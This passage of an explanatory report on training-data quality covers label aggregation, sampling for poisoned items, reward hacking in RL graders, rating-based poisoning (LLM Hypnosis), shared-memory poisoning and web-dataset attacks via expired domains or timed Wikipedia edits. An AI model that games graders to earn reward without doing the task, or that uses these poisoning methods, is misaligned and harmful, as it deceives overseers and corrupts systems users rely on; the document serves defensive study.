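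Chatbot use is now common enough in this work to be a worry. One OpenAI contractor told Cox that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught using chatbots. The instructions for reviewers, which Cox obtained, forbid them to use GPTZero or any other AI-detection tool because such tools are unreliable. Reviewers also may not use AI in their own work, even for translation or grammar. They have to judge the overall pattern of someone's work, including repeated words, telltale punctuation and suspiciously fast answers, and must not reveal what made them suspicious. Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

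Scale AI instead advised supervisors on the Google project to check entries with ZeroGPT, an AI-text detector. Banning detectors seems the better policy if a false alarm can get an honest worker fired. But human suspicion can be wrong too, and neither method shows how many workers use AI undetected. The dismissals Cox reported include only workers whom reviewers caught.

### Estimating who is right

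When workers disagree, the obvious solution is a majority vote, but this wastes information if some workers are much better than others. Suppose workers with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 answer a yes-or-no question. The most accurate one chooses "yes" and the other two choose "no". If both answers were equally likely beforehand and the workers err independently, the probability of seeing these votes is

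0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the truth is "yes", and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if the truth is "no".

The lone accurate worker is therefore right with probability 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8. Over many questions, a majority vote among these three would be right 79% of the time, which is worse than asking only the most accurate worker. The optimal rule gives a worker of accuracy *a* a weight of ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)). This is 2.2 for the accurate worker and 0.41 for each of the others, so it would take six of the weaker workers to outvote the accurate one.

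In practice the operator doesn't know these accuracies. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate them together with the true labels, now called *Dawid–Skene estimation*, for recorded answers about medical patients. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls their model a workhorse of crowdsourcing.

1. Guess the true label of every item, for instance by majority vote.
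2. Treat the guesses as correct, and count how often each worker gives label *j* when the true label is *k*. The resulting table is the worker's *confusion matrix*.
3. Use the matrices to recalculate the probability of each possible label for each item. The probability of label *k* is proportional to its overall frequency, multiplied by each worker's probability of giving the answer they gave if the truth were *k*.
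4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities in place of the guesses, until the numbers settle.

This can work without any known answers because the pattern of agreement between workers contains information about their accuracy. In the example, the accurate worker agrees with each of the others on 58% of questions, while the two weaker workers agree with each other on 52%. The first pass, which starts from majority votes, estimates the three accuracies at 0.82, 0.76 and 0.76. With enough questions, further passes gradually move these estimates towards the true values.

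*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared Dawid–Skene with majority voting in simulations with twelve workers and three labels per item. When five workers were experts and seven were mediocre, Dawid–Skene recovered 88.7% of the true labels and majority voting 85.4%. The gap was wider, 88.1% against 79.4%, when workers found one kind of item harder than the other, because Dawid–Skene's confusion matrix can record that difference, which a simple vote count ignores.

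Dawid–Skene assumes that workers err independently given the true label, and it can fail badly when they don't. Suppose the two weaker workers copy from each other. They now agree on every question, and each still agrees with the accurate worker on 58%. The method would estimate that the copiers are always right and that the best worker is right 58% of the time. Majority voting does no better, and *Social Turing Tests* (2012) noted its weakness against collusion. Fixing the labels of the gold items in step 1 and never updating them gives the estimate some outside evidence, as long as the copiers can't recognise those items.

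A lone saboteur is much less of a problem. The rater who told Cox about deliberately picking the worst answers wasn't sure it made much difference among hundreds of others, and it probably makes very little if each conversation gets several independent ratings. Dawid–Skene can use such ratings. Someone who is right only 10% of the time gets a weight of −2.2, so each vote counts as evidence for the opposite answer, while a rater who guesses gets a weight of zero. An operator that buys only one rating per conversation has no other votes to compare it with, so it has to rely on gold items alone.

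### Sampling each batch

Gold items and overlapping labels measure the workers. To check the finished product, the operator takes a random sample of each delivery and has its own reviewers inspect it. If a share *d* of the items is defective, a sample of *n* contains at least one defect with probability

1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ.

If 1% of the items in a delivery are defective, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A sample of 300 with no defects is therefore good evidence that fewer than 1% of the items are defective, however large the delivery.

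The same sample would probably miss poisoned items. If 250 of the vendor's 600,000 items are poisoned, 300 random items have only about a 12% chance of including at least one. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 7,150 items. At five minutes each, checking them would take nearly 600 hours, which a large operator could pay for. More complex items take much longer to check. Some of the training tasks in *QUEST* took an auditor over an hour each, and at that rate one person would need more than three years to check 7,150 of them.

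These figures hold only if reviewers recognise all the poison they see. If they recognise only half, the required sample doubles to about 14,300. Some poison may also be unrecognisable on its own. For example, a reviewer would have had no reason to object to the lists of numbers that planted the German backdoor.

Sampling small batches separately improves the odds of detection. If the vendor delivers 60 batches of 10,000 items and reviewers inspect 300 from each, they see 18,000 items and are almost certain to come across at least one of the 250 poisoned items. But if they recognise only one poisoned item in ten, the chance of detection is only about 53%. Knowing who wrote each item also helps. If one writer produced all the poisoned items, a single suspicious item can lead reviewers to check that writer's other 1,999, provided the vendor delivers a worker identifier with the data.

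### Accepting, reworking or rejecting a batch

The operator should set the acceptance rule before seeing the sample. Rejecting a batch for a single defect is usually too strict. With a sample of 300 items, that rule would reject a batch with a tolerable 1% defect rate about 95% of the time. Allowing up to six defects would accept such a batch about 97% of the time, and would accept a batch with 4% defects less than 5% of the time. Serious faults need a separate rule, because one apparent backdoor is a reason to stop and investigate even if the other 299 items are fine.

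When a vendor reworks a delivery, it has to find the cause of the defects and search the whole batch for more. If reviewers find 12 bad items in a sample of 300, a delivery of 600,000 probably has about 24,000, and fixing only those 12 leaves nearly all of them in place. After the rework, the operator draws a fresh sample. Repeated rework can get expensive. For *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on office software, one expert criticised each proposed task and a senior colleague decided whether to accept, revise or reject it. Many tasks went through two or three rounds, and only 45% were kept.

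Reviewers do better if they are independent of the people whose work they check. To build *MultiVerse*, a test of AI agents by Google DeepMind and others, Yang, Gun and colleagues (2026) hired one vendor to write tasks and another to check them. About 300 people at the first vendor wrote tasks, which went through three rounds of checks there. About 60 people at the second vendor then examined every delivered task and compared several AI models' attempts at it, to separate faulty tasks from those that were just difficult for the models. The two teams worked through 1,000 tasks, and the finished benchmark has 796.

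Another independent check is to have experts solve finished items without seeing the answers. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) reports a test of this kind on 20 tasks, in which one expert's solution differed from the official one. One discrepancy in 20 is consistent with a true defect rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%, so a blind test of this size can reveal widespread defects but can't show that defects are rare.

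The operator can enforce its checks on purchased data only if the contract allows it to inspect the data, reject it and demand rework. Paying by the data's measured value gives the vendor a further reason to supply good data.

### Training tasks with faulty graders

Vendors also sell tasks that a model learns from by trial and error, with an automatic grader scoring each attempt. A faulty grader can mislabel thousands of attempts, whereas a wrong label spoils only one item. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people in this industry for the research group Epoch AI, report typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per task. Their interviewees consistently named resistance to *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score without doing the task, as the most important mark of quality. Auriel W, who worked on this kind of training for Google's Gemini models, gives an example in *How to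 Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)* that would apply to the support assistant. If the grader gives credit when a ticket's status changes to "resolved", the model learns to click "resolve" whether or not the customer still has the problem.

Such faults are common in public collections of tasks. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, asked three leading AI models to pass the graders of 1,968 command-line tasks without doing the work. Given only the task descriptions, the models succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) updates the count to 409 of 1,860, or 22%. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found that graders accepted a wrong program on 14 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding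 test, and on 4 of 16 from R2E-Gym, a training collection. These samples are small, so the true rates could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

Graders can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in another coding test, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken. Some graders require details that the instructions never mention, so they reject correct programs. An AI-assisted review flagged 200 tasks as broken, and a review with five engineers per task flagged 249. The two reviews differed most on graders that check too little. Engineers identified this as the most common fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the AI-assisted review did so in 4.1%.

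There is less evidence about the tasks that vendors sell privately. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, describe the tasks that vendors supply to Chinese AI companies as unreliable, and say that two-thirds of a set released by Xiaomi leaked information through records of past code changes. They are seeking support for an auditing service, so they benefit if the problem looks serious.

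Reflection's acceptance tests for command-line tasks, both bought and built in-house, are a good model for other operators. A script containing the reference solution had to get full marks in all five runs, and a script that did nothing had to get zero in all five. Reflection also checked for leaked answers and compared the grader with the instructions. It discarded tasks that a strong model never solved, and any task on which an AI agent instructed to cheat got full marks. It worked with vendors on the faults it found. Five runs won't catch every unreliable grader, since one that fails a correct solution 10% of the time still has a 59% chance of passing all five.

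A repaired grader needs the same tests. Rajan had an AI model write additional checks for 11 faulty tasks, and 65 of the 105 checks that gave a clear result rejected the correct solution. An AI judge that only read the code had missed these faults. Zhong and colleagues alternate between an AI agent that attacks the grader and another that repairs it, and keep a repair only if an honest solution still passes. This reduced the success rate of publicly known attacks from 62% to zero on one collection, but only from 50% to 39% on another.

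The harm a faulty grader does in training probably depends on whether its mistakes are random or systematic. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites a theoretical result that a randomly erring grader still teaches the right behaviour if it accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. Systematic errors can stall training or make it collapse. In one experiment, the model's true ability fell by 7 percentage points when half the graders were too lenient. But this harm isn't inevitable. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained one model with programming tests known to accept some wrong programs and another with a stricter version. Both models improved, and the one with lenient tests did not earn a growing share of its reward from wrong programs.

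A model may still find a shortcut during training that nobody found beforehand, so some operators keep checking tasks after accepting them. *Avalon-M1* (2026) audited 147 training environments every one to three days, with 10,000 to 100,000 sessions in each round. It looked for attempts to read the grader's files and for large clusters of sessions with exactly the same score, which often meant that a constant answer was earning marks. It also reconstructed the model's work in the three highest-scoring sessions in each environment to check what the model had done.

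## Learning from users' ratings, corrections and conversations

An operator can return a bad batch of data to a vendor, but it can't hold its users to a standard in the same way. Users haven't agreed to a specification or passed a qualifying quiz, and many rate an answer only when it has pleased or annoyed them. Their great advantage is that they use the product for its real purpose. When a courier starts losing parcels, the support assistant's customers complain the same day, but the vendor's writers won't cover the problem until the operator changes their instructions.

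### Whether feedback improves the product

Users often correct a chatbot mid-conversation, for instance by pointing out that a command it suggested doesn't work. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested whether such remarks help a model repair its answers. They took 1,000 real conversations in which a user had expressed dissatisfaction, and had a model revise the answer once with the user's remark and once without it. The remark raised the share of issues fixed from 70% to 89% with Gemini 3 Flash, the larger of two models, and from 26% to 53% with Qwen3-8B. In a second test, the researchers planted errors in good answers and supplied artificial feedback, which raised the share from 86% to 96% with Gemini 3 Flash and from 43% to 78% with Qwen3-8B.

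The researchers then asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to judge which revision in each pair was better. In the real conversations where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, Gemini preferred that revision in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. An operator that relied on such a judge to decide whether feedback was worth collecting could wrongly conclude that it wasn't.

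The gains in real conversations are less certain than the gains on planted errors. An AI judge decided whether each revision had fixed the issue, and its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24, against 0.81 for the planted errors). A model given the complaint also had a rough guide to what the judge would look for. The experiment evaluated the revised answers but did not train any model on them.

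In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) trained models using user feedback and concluded that it is a noisy signal. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers in response to users' complaints, then fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on the results. For comparison, they also trained on answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from scratch without seeing the complaints. Using the complaints improved three of four scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, but lowered all four on WildBench, whose questions are longer and harder. The researchers suggest that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

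GPT-4 graded both of those tests, so the bias that Don-Yehiya and colleagues found in AI judges could explain some of the disappointing result. To find out how much, researchers would need to train a model on feedback and have people grade its answers.

Even sincere feedback can mislead a system that learns from it. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' data, a filtering model classified only 48% of the critical remarks as applicable to everyone who asked the same question. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan, an assistant that learned from this personal preference would start giving vegan recipes to everybody. Liu and colleagues found that requests whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because users thanked the model for complying with requests it should have refused. Approval from ordinary users also contributed to the flattery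 that OpenAI had to remove from GPT-4o in 2025.

### Spam filters and Tay

People were attacking systems that learn from users long before modern chatbots existed. The 2008 attack on a spam filter needed no false labels, because users were right to mark the attacker's messages as spam. A spammer with many mailboxes can also supply false labels by marking junk as legitimate.

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter, in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day because users had got it to post racist abuse. Tay is the standard example of users corrupting a system that learns from them, but an imperfect one, because some of its worst posts merely repeated what a user had told it to say. Microsoft's Chinese chatbot Xiaoice fared differently. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) mentions this contrast as a reason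 to expect different kinds of troublemaker in different places, so a defence that works for one product may not suit another.

### An attack by one ordinary user

Learning from ratings instead of conversations gives only limited protection against poisoning, even though the user who rates an answer didn't write it, as Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis*. Their attacker has an ordinary account and can only write prompts and rate the answers. The attacker gives the model a true statement and a false one, asks it to choose between them at random, and upvotes the answer whenever the model picks the false one.

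The researchers simulated this by fine-tuning Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 rated answers. Of these, 200 came from the attacker and the rest from a public collection of ordinary ratings. Most of the experiments used KTO, a training method that learns from single answers marked good or bad, much like thumbs-up clicks. One used DPO, which learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better.

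| What the attacker taught | Method | Multiple-choice tests | Open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal is real | KTO | 51–65% chose the false claim, up from 5% | Little effect |
| False financial news | KTO | 81% chose the false claim, up from 34% | Little effect |
| Insecure code | KTO | 53% chose the insecure version | 60% of programs were insecure |
| An invented animal is real | DPO | About 11% | 5% |

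The multiple-choice figures probably exaggerate the danger, because each question offered only two options, as the attacker's prompts had, whereas most users ask open questions. When the researchers asked open questions about the invented animal or the financial news, the model reverted to its earlier knowledge, even when 2,000 of the 5,000 ratings were bad. False claims appeared in 16% of open answers only after a preliminary run in which 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were bad.

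The insecure code is more worrying. The model could already write the program with or without a basic security check, so the ratings only had to make the insecure version more likely. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this is easier than teaching a new fact. The same could apply to the support assistant. It can already grant or refuse a refund, so someone who rated up every answer that granted one would only have to make those answers more likely.

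The false claim made up about 11% of choices with DPO and at least 51% with the other methods, so the paper's description of the results as comparable is hard to accept. If the difference holds for other models, the choice of training method matters a good deal. But an operator can't simply switch to DPO, because it needs two answers to the same question and a thumbs-up click rates only one.

Clean ratings did little to dilute the attack. With 100 bad ratings on financial news among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false claim 73% of the time. This supports the view that the number of bad items matters more than their share, at least for a subject that the clean ratings rarely cover. But 200 bad ratings among the support assistant's 300,000 would be a share of 0.07%, about a fifteenth of the lowest share in that comparison. The comparison doesn't show whether the pattern holds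 at so low a share.

General ability hardly changed, as in the medical misinformation study. Scores on a short test of academic knowledge stayed at around 60% after the attack with the invented animal.

### Limiting each account

One person could submit all 200 of those ratings from one account. The simplest defence is to limit how many ratings from each account can enter a round of training. If the limit is *k*, an attacker needs at least *B*/*k* accounts to get *B* bad ratings into a round. With a limit of five, an attacker needs at least 100 accounts to get 500 bad ratings in.

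Whether this deters anyone depends on the price of an account. Many platforms make new users enter a code from a text message, and sellers openly offer to pass this check for others. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that in the year to July 2025 this cost an average of $0.26 per check in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $4.93 in Japan.

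A limit also discards honest ratings. Suppose 90,000 of the support assistant's accounts submit two ratings each and 10,000 heavy users submit twelve each, for a total of 300,000.

| Limit per account | Accounts needed for 500 bad ratings | Cost at the US price | Cost at the Japanese price | Honest ratings kept, of 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $0.26 | $4.93 | 300,000 |
| 20 | 25 | $6.50 | $123 | 300,000 |
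| 5 | 100 | $26 | $493 | 230,000 |
| 1 | 500 | $130 | $2,465 | 100,000 |

A limit of 20 ratings per account discards none of this operator's honest ratings and stops a casual vandal who has only one account. Lowering the limit to five discards 23% of the honest ratings, all from the heaviest users, who may know the product's faults best, but raises the attacker's cost at the US price from $6.50 to $26. Even if an attack needed 5% of all ratings, or 15,000, an attacker facing the limit of five could buy the necessary 3,000 accounts for about $780.

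The real cost is somewhat higher than these figures because some purchases fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% with another. Platforms can recognise and block many of the cheap virtual phone numbers, but numbers from physical SIM cards are harder to tell from a normal customer's. Even if an attacker paid for every failed attempt at the worse seller, 100 working accounts would cost only about $124.

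Organised groups already run accounts in far larger numbers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that three Chinese AI companies used to copy the abilities of its Claude models. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned. These groups wanted Claude's answers and showed no interest in rating them, but 20,000 accounts giving five ratings each could supply 100,000, a third of what the support assistant receives from all its users.

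An operator can tie the limit to something harder to get than a phone number. If the support assistant learned only from customers with a completed order, an attacker would have to place 100 orders to create 100 fake customers. At $20 each, the orders would cost $2,000, although the attacker could get most of that back by returning the goods. The assistant would also stop learning from people who gave up before buying anything, some of whom may have given up because of the assistant.

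### Delays, identity checks and discarded ratings

Limits work better if the operator also has time to find accounts controlled by the same party. Anthropic traced some of the copying through shared payment methods and synchronised activity, which show up only after the accounts have been active for a while. An operator that waits 30 days before training on a rating can discard all of such a group's ratings before they affect the model. It is also unlikely to mistake the 500 screen-reader users for such a group, because they don't share a payment method.

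The delay makes the product learn more slowly. If the company changes its returns policy on the first of the month, the assistant trains for the next 30 days on ratings that reward the old answer. The operator could make exceptions for urgent corrections that a member of staff has confirmed.

A minimum account age works in a similar way, and a patient attacker can get around it by opening accounts early and leaving them idle. It also excludes new customers, whose problems with a first order or a forgotten password may be the ones the assistant handles worst.

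Identity checks seem to raise the price of fake accounts. The University of Cambridge attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification, and the Japanese price is 19 times the American one. However, DomainTools' *SecuritySnack*, a security company's survey of account sellers, lists a shop that appears to sell TikTok accounts that have already passed China's real-name check. Few honest customers will show a passport to leave a rating, and the operator would have to protect the documents of those who did.

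The attack by Hillel and colleagues depends on prompts that supply the answer, so another defence is for the operator to discard a rating if the rated answer mostly repeats text from the user's prompt. This would also discard ratings on some ordinary requests, such as choosing between two subject lines for an email or correcting the grammar of a paragraph. Attackers could adapt by hinting at the false answer instead of stating it. The paper's main experiments measured the attack but did not test any defences, so the value of such a filter is a matter of judgement for now.

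As a compromise, an operator could let user ratings influence tone, length and format, but take facts and security practices only from sources it has checked. A thumbs-up on a corrected paragraph is good evidence that the model followed an instruction, but poor evidence that anything in the paragraph is true.

The most cautious approach uses a complaint only to select an answer for review, and has the operator's own staff or a trusted vendor write the correction. An attacker can then waste reviewers' time but cannot choose what the model learns. If one in ten of the support assistant's 300,000 ratings were a complaint, reviewing the complaints at five minutes each would take 2,500 hours. Some operators may prefer to use payment rules that reward honest rating, but most users are not paid to rate.

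### Separating helpers from trolls

A *trust score* gives more weight to users whose past contributions look reliable. Ju and colleagues at Meta ran the best-known early test of this idea, using far smaller models than today's. They used about 200 examples, around ten from each user, to train a classifier to recognise unsafe messages. Half the users were helpers who labelled everything correctly, and the rest were simulated trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time in the main experiment.

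To find the trolls, the researchers split the data into several parts and checked each part with a model trained on the others. They counted a user's label as suspicious if it differed from the model's prediction. They then tried three approaches: removing suspicious items, removing users who had too many of them, and removing both the worst users and everyone else's suspicious items.

| Data used for training | Error with ordinary trolls | Error with "gaslight" trolls | Error with helpers only |
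|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 31% | 21% | 4% |
| Without suspicious items | 19% | 31% | 5% |
| Without suspicious users | 23% | 38% | 6% |
| Without either | 12% | 28% | 5% |
| Without any troll data (the ideal) | 8% | 5% | 4% |

The combined method removed most of the damage done by ordinary trolls. Only 54% of the items it removed were mislabelled, so it also threw away a lot of good data. When every user was honest, it raised the error from 4% to 5%.

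Ju and colleagues also tried a softer method, which scores each item by

*score* = *αf* + (1 − *α*)*g*,

where *f* is the probability that the checking model assigns to the user's label, *g* is the average of *f* over the same user's other items, and *α* sets how much the single item counts. Suppose *α* is 0.5 and two users each submit an item with *f* = 0.4. The first user's other items average 0.9 and the second's average 0.3, so the scores are 0.65 and 0.35. If the operator keeps items that score above 0.5, the first user's odd label survives and the second user's doesn't. This method brought the error with ordinary trolls down to 15% and left it at 4% when everyone was honest.

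All these filters failed against what the paper calls gaslight trolls, who submit only subtly unsafe messages and always label them safe. The classifier performed worse with filtering than with no defence, probably because nobody else submitted messages of this kind, so the checking model had no correct examples to learn from and tended to accept the trolls' labels. The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* is in much the same position, because the attack concerns an imaginary animal that no honest user has an opinion about. A trust score that depends on agreement with other users is therefore weakest on subjects that only the attacker talks about.

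This kind of filter would probably also classify the support assistant's screen-reader users as trolls. An attacker who knows about the filter can keep a good score by submitting nine honest ratings for every bad one.

The error rates are poor forecasts for real products, because trolls rarely make up half of a product's users and a classifier with 200 training examples is unusually easy to disrupt. But the researchers found some support in real data from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta had opened to the public. Paid reviewers rated 31% of the human messages in a sample as poor, and scores that took account of a user's other messages identified poor messages more accurately than scores for single messages.

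### Memory shared between users

When an assistant has stored memory, a bad contribution can do harm without first getting through a round of training, a step the discussion so far has assumed is necessary. In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, O'Flaherty (2026) quotes a security analyst who explains that a planted fact may resurface weeks later in a conversation unrelated to the attacker.

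The danger is greatest when many users share one memory. If each customer of the support assistant has a separate store, a customer who insists that the refund period is 90 days mostly misleads the assistant about their own case. If customers share a store, the assistant may repeat the claim to everyone. *MemPoison* (2026) points to workplace assistants in Slack and Discord that collect facts from a group's messages, where any member, or anyone who has taken over a member's account, can influence the answers others receive.

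Published success rates for such attacks vary widely with the test conditions. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, studied an assistant that answers hospital staff's questions about patient records and keeps past questions and solutions in a shared memory. The attacker, posing as an ordinary member of staff, tried to make it return one patient's data under another patient's number. With GPT-4o-mini and an empty memory, the attack succeeded in 62% of attempts. When the memory held six honest entries, two of them about the patient concerned, the rate fell to about 7%. With a Llama model, the rate fell from 53% to zero.

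The honest entries help because the assistant retrieves only the few stored items most similar to the new question, and good items displace the bad one. A shared memory is therefore most vulnerable when it is new, or when a question concerns something nobody has asked about. The experiment used a single pair of patients, so the exact rates mean little. The same researchers tried giving each entry a trust score but found the threshold hard to set, because a strict one could block every entry and a loose one let subtle attacks through.

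Memory shared between users can cause errors without any attacker. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, give the example of a user who tells a hospital assistant that "last year" means the past 12 months. The assistant stores this definition and later applies it to a request from a colleague who means the previous calendar year. In tests with GPT-4o, such conventions made the assistant fail 57% to 71% of later tasks that it had completed correctly without them. The researchers chose tasks that a stored convention was likely to affect, so the rate in everyday use would be lower. On one of the two hospital databases used in the tests, nearly all the failures were confident wrong answers, which users cannot easily notice.

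One remedy is to clean each entry before storing it. Yang and colleagues had a language model rewrite entries to remove personal preferences and local conventions, and store nothing if it couldn't separate them from the useful content. This cut the share of spoiled tasks from 57% to 6% for a Slack assistant that stored only conversations. It worked less well for the hospital assistant, which also stored program code, because the rewriting removed a convention from the text but left it in the code. The share fell from 60% to 41% on one database and from 71% to 33% on the other.

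Keeping a separate memory for each user is a more dependable solution. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports experiments in which dividing the memory by user, or checking who owns an entry before using it, stopped one user's information from reaching another. The experiments tested leaks of private data, but a false entry would have to take the same path to reach another user. Separation also prevents users from benefiting from one another's discoveries. The support assistant could sensibly let customers write only to their own memory and let only staff add to the shared one.

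Keeping each user's store separate doesn't protect it against text the assistant reads for that user. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that plant text in web pages, documents and emails. The attacks succeeded about half the time on average across two software agents, and an agent that saved and retrieved memories more readily was easier to attack. Defences that look for hidden commands missed some attacks because a false statement need not look like a command.

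Checking memories takes little extra computing, at least with private stores. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four defences on ordinary conversations with no attack present. They increased the tokens processed by 0% to 4.5%, and none detectably reduced accuracy, although the test could have missed a loss of two or three percentage points. But a filter that judged each memory just before it was used withheld at least one from 14.9% of questions, and a blind review of 50 such decisions found good grounds for only two. A filter that checked messages before storing anything blocked just 0.4% of them. The filter applied just before use was given a short extract without its context, and could reject the same harmless memory each time a question called for it.

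## Accepting datasets, code and models from developers and the open web

An operator can reject a vendor's delivery or close a user's account, but it often has no agreement with the people who publish the datasets, code and models it downloads. Without one, nobody owes it a correction if a dataset is wrong. The publisher may also change a file after the operator has checked it.

Ready-made models are even harder to check, because many publishers release a model's parameters without its training data. When the support assistant's operator downloads a pretrained language model, it usually can't inspect the enormous amount of text that shaped the model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that contamination in a shared model is easy to hide and can spread to every system built on it. Programming tools carry similar risks but have attracted little research. Of the papers Huang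 and colleagues surveyed, 218 covered risks to data, models, prompts or code, and only eight covered the tools for developing and deploying models.

### Checking a download

The operator can decide what enters its own systems, though it can't control the publisher. Each step of a typical intake procedure proves only a fairly narrow claim.

| Step | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
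| Pin a version | Everyone on the project is asking for the same release | Whether that release is any good |
| Compare hashes | The file is identical to the one the publisher hashed | Whether the publisher's file was good |
| Verify the signature | The holder of a particular key signed this exact file | Whether the holder is honest, or a thief |
| Record licence and origin | What the publisher claimed on a given date | Whether the claim is true |
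| Scan for executable content | The file contains no dangerous code that the scanner recognises | New kinds of code, and anything the model has learned |
| Keep a bill of materials | Which products contain which components | What is inside a component whose maker won't say |

Many download sites let a name such as "latest" point to whatever the publisher uploaded most recently. *Pinning* means asking for one fixed release instead, and ideally keeping a private copy of it. The drawback is that the operator also misses corrections until someone reviews and pins a newer release.

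A *cryptographic hash* is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. With SHA-256, a common method, changing a single character produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. The operator calculates the hash of its download and compares it with the one the publisher announced. It should get the announced hash from somewhere other than the download page, since an attacker who can replace the file there can probably replace the hash too.

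A *digital signature* ties the hash to a person or organisation. The publisher signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If only the publisher has the private key, a valid signature shows who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the file is good. In 2024, an engineer found malicious code hidden in XZ Utils, a compression tool common on Linux computers. A trusted maintainer had put it there, so the signatures on the releases were valid.

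The operator may later have to show that it was allowed to use a dataset. A publisher can change the licence terms between versions, so the operator should save the text it relied on. The uploader may also have had no right to license everything in the dataset.

The operator needs to scan model files because some can contain code as well as numbers. Python's "pickle" format, long a common way to save models, can include instructions that run as soon as someone opens the file. The operator can scan such files and open them only on an isolated machine, or require a format such as safetensors, which holds only numbers and descriptions. Neither precaution removes a backdoor that the model has learned, because the backdoor is stored in the numbers.

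A *bill of materials* lists everything that went into a product. The support assistant's list would include the pretrained model, each dataset, the training code and the software libraries, all with versions and hashes. The operator may have to list the pretrained model's training data as "unknown". SPDX and CycloneDX, two standard formats for listing software components, can now describe datasets and models too. If a publisher announces that a dataset was faulty, the operator can look up which of its own products used that dataset.

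### Making a provenance record

A bill of materials is not detailed enough to show where a particular answer in the training set came from. The operator needs a *provenance record*, a tamper-evident record of who supplied each item, when, and what was done to it. If a developer sends the support assistant's operator 20,000 conversations, the operator can build the record as follows.

1. Hash every item on arrival, before anyone cleans or reformats it.
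2. Write down the contributor, the date, the version and the licence.
3. At every processing step, add an entry with the hash of the input, the version of the code, the hash of the output and the name of the person who approved it.
4. When removing duplicates, keep the names of all the contributors who supplied the same item, not just the one whose copy survived.
5. At the start of each training run, save the exact list of items that went into it.

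To make the record tamper-evident, the operator can chain its entries together. If *r*ᵢ is the text of entry *i* and *H* is the hash function, the entry gets the fingerprint

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ).

Each fingerprint depends on the one before, so altering entry 500 changes every fingerprint from there on. Someone with full control of the log could recalculate them all, but the operator can make this detectable by regularly depositing the newest fingerprint with an outside party. One SHA-256 hash for each of the assistant's million items takes up only 32 megabytes, because each hash is 32 bytes long.

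The chain proves that nobody has changed the entries since the last deposit, but not that they were true to begin with. If an operator starts keeping records after two years of collecting data, its entries for those two years will be guesses, even though the chain protects them from changes. A careful record also makes it much easier to undo damage.

### Swapped images and timed edits

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that without such checks, someone could replace images in a dataset after its publication. They studied ten image datasets that consisted only of links and captions, so users had to download the images from the original websites, sometimes years after the publisher had collected the links. By then some of the websites' domain names had expired, and anyone could buy them and put up different images.

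At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, one of the datasets, or about 40,000 images, by spending less than $60 a year on expired domains. The researchers bought some expired domains, served no images from them, and over six months counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. They then replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on it. The model misclassified a chosen image in the way they wanted 60% of the time. The researchers found no sign that anyone had carried out such an attack on the real LAION-400M.

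The same study describes an attack on Wikipedia, which regularly publishes complete snapshots of its articles. A program copies the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could insert a falsehood into an article shortly before it is copied. Editors might remove the falsehood within minutes, but it would remain in the snapshot. From records of past edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get falsehoods into the snapshot's copies of 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way. They add that bans and limits on editing would probably keep a real attacker well below that figure.

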